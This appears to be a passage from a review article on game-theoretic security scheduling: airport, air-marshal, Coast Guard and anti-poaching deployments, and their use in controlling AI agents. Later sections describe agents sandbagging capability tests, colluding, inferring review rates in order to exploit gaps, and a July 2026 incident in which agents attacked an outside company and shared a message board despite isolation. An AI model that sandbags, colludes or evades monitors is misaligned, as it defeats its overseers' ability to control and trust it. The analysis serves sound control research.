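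In collusion tests by Nakamura and colleagues, some agents failed to carry out their own plans. Such failures make an attacker less dangerous on average, but they make its next move harder to predict from its payoffs. A solver could use the observed probability of each reply instead of assuming a best response, as Zhu's conjectural equilibrium does, but it would need to measure those probabilities again whenever the model or prompt changed.

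### Designing the agent's payoffs

A designer who trains or deploys an agent can sometimes change its payoffs rather than only predict how it will respond to them. Economists call this mechanism design, and recent press coverage calls it reverse game theory. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. The designer commits to a rule that sets the agent's rewards or permissions, then the agent reports its type and acts. The designer is therefore a Stackelberg leader, and the paper works out the equilibria by hand for several simple games.

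In most of these games, the right action equals some number θ and the designer's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², where *a* is the agent's action. A biased agent has payoff −(*a* − θ − *b*)², so without further incentives it chooses θ + *b*. Suppose the designer can learn θ afterwards and adds a reward of −*k*(*a* − θ)². The agent's best action is then θ + *b*/(1 + *k*). With a bias of 3, setting *k* to 2 reduces the error from 3 to 1, and setting it to 29 reduces the error to 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents need not cost money and have no upper limit, so the designer can make *k* as large as they like. In this example, learning θ is harder than setting a large *k*.

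#### Agents that hide what they can do

In one of the paper's examples, an agent sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs badly on a test whose result determines which actions the designer permits later. A capable agent can pretend to be weak, but a weak agent can't fake abilities it lacks. In the earlier security game, by contrast, either type of poacher could pose as the other.

This limit helps the designer only if the more capable agents are also less biased. The designer can then give capable agents more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their abilities, and the designer does as well as if it knew every agent's type. If the more capable agents are more biased, the designer would want to restrict them more tightly, and they would perform badly to avoid this. Testing is then useless, and the designer can do no better than give all agents the same set of permitted actions.

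Another example uses a weak AI monitor to control a stronger agent. The monitor sees the agent's bias but not θ, and it may be biased itself. It chooses the agent's reward rule from a list provided by the designer. Bergemann and colleagues construct a list for which the monitor's only best choice makes θ the agent's only best action, whatever bias either has. This result is stronger than a defence that works on average, but it holds only if both respond to rewards as the model assumes.

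Bergemann and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that if a system's choices are coherent and stable, a designer can describe them as if the system were maximising some payoff. They do not claim that AI systems literally have preferences, but they expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. Their examples, they say, are deliberately simplified groundwork for more serious experiments. They also note that the payoff usually depends on the agent's instructions, so a reward rule calculated for one task may fail when the same agent receives another.

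## The record outside simulation

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a Stackelberg solver to schedule checkpoints in August 2007. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard later adopted similar systems, and wildlife rangers use a related one against poachers. These deployments show that security staff can supply payoffs and will follow a computed schedule, but they provide much less evidence about whether the schedules prevent attacks.

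### Checkpoints and dog patrols in Los Angeles

The airport's system, ARMOR, randomises which inbound roads have a vehicle checkpoint and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe a game with 784 possible assignments of dog teams and eight attacker actions (attacking one of seven terminals, or not attacking). The police asked for four attacker types, and DOBSS, the solver described earlier, handled all four within 80 seconds.

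The payoffs came from the police and other experts. For each road, they considered how likely a checkpoint was to catch an attacker in that road's traffic, how much damage an attack from there could do, and how capable the attacker was. The game is general-sum, because even an attacker who is caught may gain from the publicity. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, say that attackers would be the ideal source for their own payoffs, but experts' estimates have to be used instead. The experts' formulas are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

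Most of the published results are payoffs calculated inside the model. The table gives averages over four versions of the dog-patrol game.

| Schedule | Dog teams | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every terminal equally likely | 6 | −1.47 |
| ARMOR | 3 | 1.11 |
| ARMOR | 5 | 3.38 |
| ARMOR | 6 | 4.41 |

ARMOR does better with three teams than uniform randomisation does with six. However, the solver picks the schedule with the highest payoff under the model's assumptions, so with the same number of teams it could not have done worse than uniform randomisation. The size of the gap is informative only if the experts' payoff estimates are about right.

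Jain and colleagues also compared ARMOR with the airport's earlier practice. The police used to rotate checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes, and never used the same checkpoint two days running. In the simulation, one checkpoint moved among five roads while an attacker watched for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. The attacker could partly predict both a fixed cycle and a random schedule without repeats, and both gave the defender a lower payoff than ARMOR did. The simulation assigned random values to the roads, so it shows that a predictable pattern hurts the defender but not how much it did so at the airport.

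In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010), Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues checked some of the model's assumptions. In the dog-patrol game, the defender's payoff changed little when an indifferent attacker broke ties at random or against the defender, instead of in the defender's favour. Quadrupling the defender's losses from successful attacks did not change the schedules for one or three checkpoints. But that change affected every target alike, and Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary errors in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

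The police can override a schedule, and ARMOR warns them if they force an unlikely checkpoint or forbid a likely one. In practice they did not change the schedules. Officers objected to an early version that planned the dog patrols in too much detail, so the researchers gave officers more freedom within each assignment.

#### What the checkpoints found

Airport checkpoints detected four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, the first full year with it. The monthly rate rose nearly tenfold.

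Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints varied. Taylor and colleagues explain that the police staffed only one checkpoint a day until a larger security budget paid for several. More searches would find more drugs under almost any schedule, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the number of vehicles searched.

The checkpoints also found guns, including 16 handguns and six other firearms in a single stop in January 2009. Taylor and colleagues take that month's finds as a sign that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. However, the records do not show that any of the drivers planned an attack.

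### Air marshals on international flights

IRIS assigns air marshals to international flights. The Federal Air Marshal Service began using it in a pilot programme in October 2009. Each marshal flies a tour that returns to the home city, and cannot take overlapping flights.

The airport's experts could discuss a handful of roads and terminals one by one, but one test of IRIS covered 2,571 flights in a week. Entering four payoffs for each flight would have required 10,284 numbers. Officers instead rate attributes that many flights share, and IRIS combines the ratings into a value for each flight. This reduced the number of entries to 114, but one wrong rating affects every flight with that attribute.

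The ratings also depend on judgement. A report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the service had consulted 30 experts about flight risks. According to HSToday, the report described their views as "intuitive, qualitative perceptions". This description covers the service's risk assessment in general, not IRIS specifically, but a solver that used such values would carry any errors in them into its schedules.

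In a simulation with real flight times and invented payoffs, a uniform random schedule earned the defender 81 per cent of what IRIS earned. As with ARMOR, the comparison used the solver's own model to score the schedules, so the solver was bound to win. The service ran an internal evaluation and concluded that IRIS met its requirements, but it kept the details secret.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the Federal Air Marshal Service, had data on how well passenger screening and explosives-detection dogs worked but none for air marshals. GAO (2024) reiterates that TSA had no way to assess how well its measures deterred attacks. It also reports that TSA and the marshal service had largely carried out GAO's 20 recommendations by August 2024.

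### Why fewer attacks are hard to show

According to Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*, US officials cited the lack of a major attack on a US airliner as proof that their measures worked. Such a record is weak evidence because attacks are rare. Suppose an airport faces an attack once every 20 years on average and a better schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is then 61 per cent with the old schedule and 78 per cent with the new one, so ten such years would barely help tell the schedules apart.

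More airports would provide more data. With 100 airports on each schedule for ten years, researchers would expect about 50 attacks under the old schedule and 25 under the new one. But attackers can choose where to strike, and if the new schedule drives them to airports on the old one, the comparison will show a large benefit even when the total number of attacks stays the same. Taylor and colleagues count such a shift as a success because ARMOR's purpose is to defend the protected airport, but a government responsible for all 200 would see no gain.

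Switching one airport between the old and new schedules doesn't solve the problem either. Attackers watch for weeks or months before they act, so they would respond to the alternation rather than to either schedule alone. Jain and colleagues decided against such a study for this reason, and because traffic, politics and the attackers would have to stay constant. Taylor and colleagues add that turning off a security measure could be unethical.

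There is no record of deterrence, because nobody can count the attackers who looked at the schedule and decided not to attack. Mock attacks by security staff test the real defences, but they are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and one attempt may not represent what other attackers would do.

### People as attackers in the laboratory

Researchers can at least test how people respond to a schedule. The ARMOR team had volunteers play a game in which pirates guarding treasure stood in for police guarding airport terminals. The volunteers saw the payoffs, chose where to attack and received more money for better results. Some knew the pirates' exact probabilities, while others had limited information or none.

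Taylor and colleagues report that ARMOR's schedules earned the defender more than uniform randomisation against volunteers in every condition, often by a large margin. This is better evidence than the calculations because the volunteers were free to make mistakes. However, the volunteers were not terrorists, and uniform randomisation is a weak baseline. The researchers also found that schedules designed to exploit people's mistakes could do even better against some volunteers.

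#### Quantal response

Quantal response is a way to model such mistakes. The attacker chooses better options more often, but not always. If *u_i* is the attacker's expected payoff from option *i*, the probability of choosing it is:

*q_i* = exp(λ · *u_i*) / Σ exp(λ · *u_j*)

The sum runs over all the attacker's options. When λ is 0, the options are all equally likely. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing a best response. Small mistakes are more common than large ones because the probabilities depend on the differences in payoff.

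In the general-sum audit, the attacker values resource A at 4 and B at 1, while the defender loses 1 if an attack on A succeeds and 4 if an attack on B succeeds. If the defender audits A with probability 0.46 and B otherwise, the attacker expects 4 × 0.54 = 2.16 from A and 0.46 from B. With λ = 1.5, the exponentials of λ times these payoffs are about 25.5 and 2.0, so the attacker chooses A with probability 25.5/27.5, or about 93 per cent.

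The next table compares this defence with auditing A with probability 0.79, which is close to the best commitment against a perfectly rational attacker.

| Attacker | Expected loss at 0.79 | Expected loss at 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, chooses at random | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| λ = 1.5 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| λ = 4 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Always best-responds | 0.21 | 0.54 |

At 0.79, the attacker is almost indifferent between A and B, so even a fairly careful one often picks B and causes the larger loss. At 0.46, the defender leaves A exposed more often but gives the attacker a clear reason to choose it. The 0.46 defence does better against every attacker in the table except the perfectly rational one.

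The meaning of a λ value depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a value measured in one game can't simply be used in another.

*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2011 experiment by Yang and colleagues that compared models of how people behave in security games. Quantal response predicted the volunteers' choices better than the other models did, which persuaded the designers of the Coast Guard's system to stop assuming a perfect best response.

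### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

PROTECT has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. It randomises when a patrol starts, which parts of the port it visits, and what the crew does in each. Defense Media Network reports that the port's relatively simple geography helped make it the test site.

The researchers first treated every target as a separate stop. They would have needed travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the resulting schedules would have controlled the crews too closely. They therefore grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A longer activity in an area gives the crew a better chance of stopping an attack there. If an activity stops an attack with probability *c*, the defender's expected payoff is:

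*c* · R + (1 − *c*) · P

R is the defender's payoff for stopping the attack and P is its payoff if the attack succeeds. In the paper's example, *c* is 0.5, R is 150 and P is −50, so the expected payoff is 50. A risk analysis company supplied the target values, based on estimates of economic damage, injuries and deaths. PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum to avoid estimating the attackers' payoffs separately.

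#### Choosing λ

Nobody had data from which to estimate λ for terrorists. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chooses targets almost at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always attacks the best target. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so An and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 4. They computed a defence for each of several assumed values and tested it against attackers whose λ values were spread evenly over the range. The defence for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff. An and colleagues say that choosing λ is complex and needs more work.

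Because the game is zero-sum, planning for an attacker with a particular λ gives up part of the equilibrium defence's worst-case guarantee. In the zero-sum version of the audit, a defender who assumes λ = 1.5 should audit A with probability 0.88. This defender loses 0.74 on average against such an attacker, compared with 0.80 for the equilibrium defence, but loses 0.88 against a perfect best response.

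Simulations by An and colleagues suggest that this trade can be worthwhile when patrols don't go to plan. They varied the probability of protecting each target by up to 0.1 or 0.2, as might happen when a crew is called away. The quantal defence then did better than the equilibrium defence for every λ they tested, up to 6. The quantal defence typically has only one weakest target, whereas the equilibrium defence usually leaves several targets equally attractive, so a random error is likely to weaken at least one of them.

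#### Before and after

An and colleagues compared real patrol records with the new schedules. Before PROTECT, patrols were frequent on one day of the week and rare on another, and the most valuable targets did not consistently get the most visits. Under PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard had redrawn the areas in the meantime, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the change in pattern is good evidence that PROTECT made the patrols less predictable.

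Random schedules don't always look random to the people who use them. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program was faulty. With one patrol a day and 24 equally likely starting hours, each hour has about an 8 per cent chance of never coming up in 60 days, so on average about two of the 24 would be missing.

The evidence about attackers is weaker. The Coast Guard set up a team to assess the port from the viewpoint of a terrorist linked to al-Qaeda, and the team judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported illicit activity after PROTECT began, though there were no documented reports before. The Coast Guard had not added boats or staff. But the same team had given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the effect of the guidance can't be separated from that of the schedule. It was also unclear how much illicit activity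 earlier crews had seen but not reported.

The Coast Guard considered the trial a success. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed. Adoption shows that the users found the system worth having, but not that it reduced attacks.

### Predicting where poachers will strike

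Wildlife rangers face attacks far more often than airport police do, because poachers set many snares. Rangers can record where they find the snares, and PAWS uses these records to plan patrols. Its early versions combined randomised patrols with a quantal-response model of how poachers weigh the animals in an area against the risk of being caught. Later versions rely more on machine learning to predict where rangers will find snares. The payoffs therefore depend partly on poachers' past behaviour and less on expert judgements of what poachers want.

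Patrol records can mislead, because rangers find snares only where they look. Suppose they visit the north of a park 100 times and find snares on 20 visits, and visit the south ten times and find snares on two. The north has ten times as many finds, but rangers found snares on 20 per cent of visits in both areas. If thick vegetation in the south makes rangers miss the snares on half the visits when they are present, snares were actually there on 40 per cent of visits. A model trained on the raw counts would send even more patrols north.

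PAWS has helped rangers remove tens of thousands of traps in countries including Cambodia and Uganda. Each removal directly benefits wildlife, so this record is more concrete than any from the airport or the ports. The total doesn't show how many traps the same rangers would have found on their usual routes. A field test could measure that by sending rangers the same distance through areas with high and low predicted risk, without telling them which were which, and comparing the traps found per kilometre.

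Even a successful test of this kind would measure how well the model predicts poaching, not whether patrols deter it. Poachers can move when patrols become more frequent. If rangers then stop visiting areas with low predicted risk, snares there go unrecorded and the data keep making those areas look safe. Patrols therefore need some randomness, both to prevent poachers from anticipating them and to check the model's predictions.

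### Emulated computer networks

Computer-network defenders can test their methods in an emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines and is more realistic than a simulator but is not a working company network. An attack program has to exploit a real weakness, and a real intrusion detector raises the alerts, including false ones caused by ordinary traffic. Emulation is far slower than a simulator such as CybORG, so training a defence there from scratch is usually impractical.

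Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, combine emulation with simulation. They run attacks in an emulated network, record the alerts, and use that data to set the probabilities in a simulator. They train the defence in the simulator, then test it in the emulated network. In their early work, the defender mainly decides when to act, because acting too early disrupts legitimate users and acting too late lets the intruder go further. Under their assumptions, the best strategy is to act once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. They later extended this to a game in which the attacker also chooses when to act.

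A simplified case shows what can go wrong between simulation and emulation. Suppose the defender receives a penalty of 2 for acting when there is no intrusion and 10 for waiting when there is one. The defender should act when the probability of an intrusion is above one in six. That probability starts at 1 per cent, and an intruder triggers an alert in half of time steps.

| Consecutive alerts | Probability of intrusion if false alerts occur in 5% of steps | If they occur in 20% of steps |
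|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 91% | 14% |
| 4 | 99% | 28% |

A defence trained with a false-alert rate of 5 per cent acts after two alerts. If the rate on the real machines is 20 per cent, the probability of an intrusion at that point is only 6 per cent, and the defence will mostly interrupt innocent users. Testing on emulated machines can reveal this error before deployment, and measuring the alerts on those machines before training can prevent it.

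In an emulation, researchers still decide which exploits the attack program can use and how the artificial users behave. If a defence performs as well in the emulation as in the simulator, that is evidence that the simulator is accurate, but the defence may still fail against an attack that neither includes.

### How AI agents differ from patrol opponents

Jain and colleagues list four features that make a security problem suitable for their approach: the players are intelligent, they can observe one another's strategies, some targets matter more than others, and the defender cannot cover everything. Systems of AI agents often have all four. For example, a company that cannot review every action its agents take can use a program to select actions at random, with dangerous ones more likely to be selected. The patrol systems also had several advantages that are harder to reproduce.

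In ARMOR's dog-patrol game, the attacker had eight actions, and experts could discuss each one. An AI agent that writes code or messages has too many possible actions to list. Designers can borrow from the patrol systems by grouping actions, as PROTECT groups targets, or by rating shared attributes, as IRIS does. Both methods require the designer to know roughly what needs protection. In the July 2026 incident, however, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test they were taking.

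Each patrol system serves one organisation that sets the payoffs and controls the schedule, but an AI agent may use one company's model, another's software and a third's servers. If each company protects only its own part, a better defence at one can move the attack to another, as with the airports.

An attacker at an airport may see one schedule a day, while an AI agent might collect 1,000 observations in an hour. If the defender reviews a certain action 80 per cent of the time, an attacker's estimate of that probability has a standard error of about 13 percentage points after nine observations and 1.3 points after 1,000. If agents can tell when a review has taken place, they fit the Stackelberg assumption of an informed attacker better than people do. They could also discover a weakness before anyone had time to recompute the defence.

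The evidence for quantal response comes from people who make one choice at a time. In the audit example, an attacker with λ = 1.5 picks its worse option 7 per cent of the time. If 100 such agents choose independently, at least one will almost certainly pick it. If that option turns out to be better than expected and the agents can share results, the rest can switch to it. A defence that relies on attackers making mistakes may therefore stop working once one of those mistakes succeeds.

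Defenders of AI-agent systems can measure their results much more easily than airports can. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about fraud and computer intrusion, where attacks are frequent, people can often identify the detector's mistakes afterwards, and defenders can test several methods on the same live data. By randomly assigning its agents' tasks to two review schedules, a company could collect in days the kind of evidence that would take an airport more than a century. If 1 per cent of tasks led to an attack under the old schedule and the new one halved that rate, 10,000 tasks on each would produce about 100 attacks under the old schedule and 50 under the new.

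The comparison would still miss attacks that nobody recognised, and it would work only if agents on one schedule could not learn from those on the other. The agents in the July 2026 incident were supposed to be isolated too, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board.
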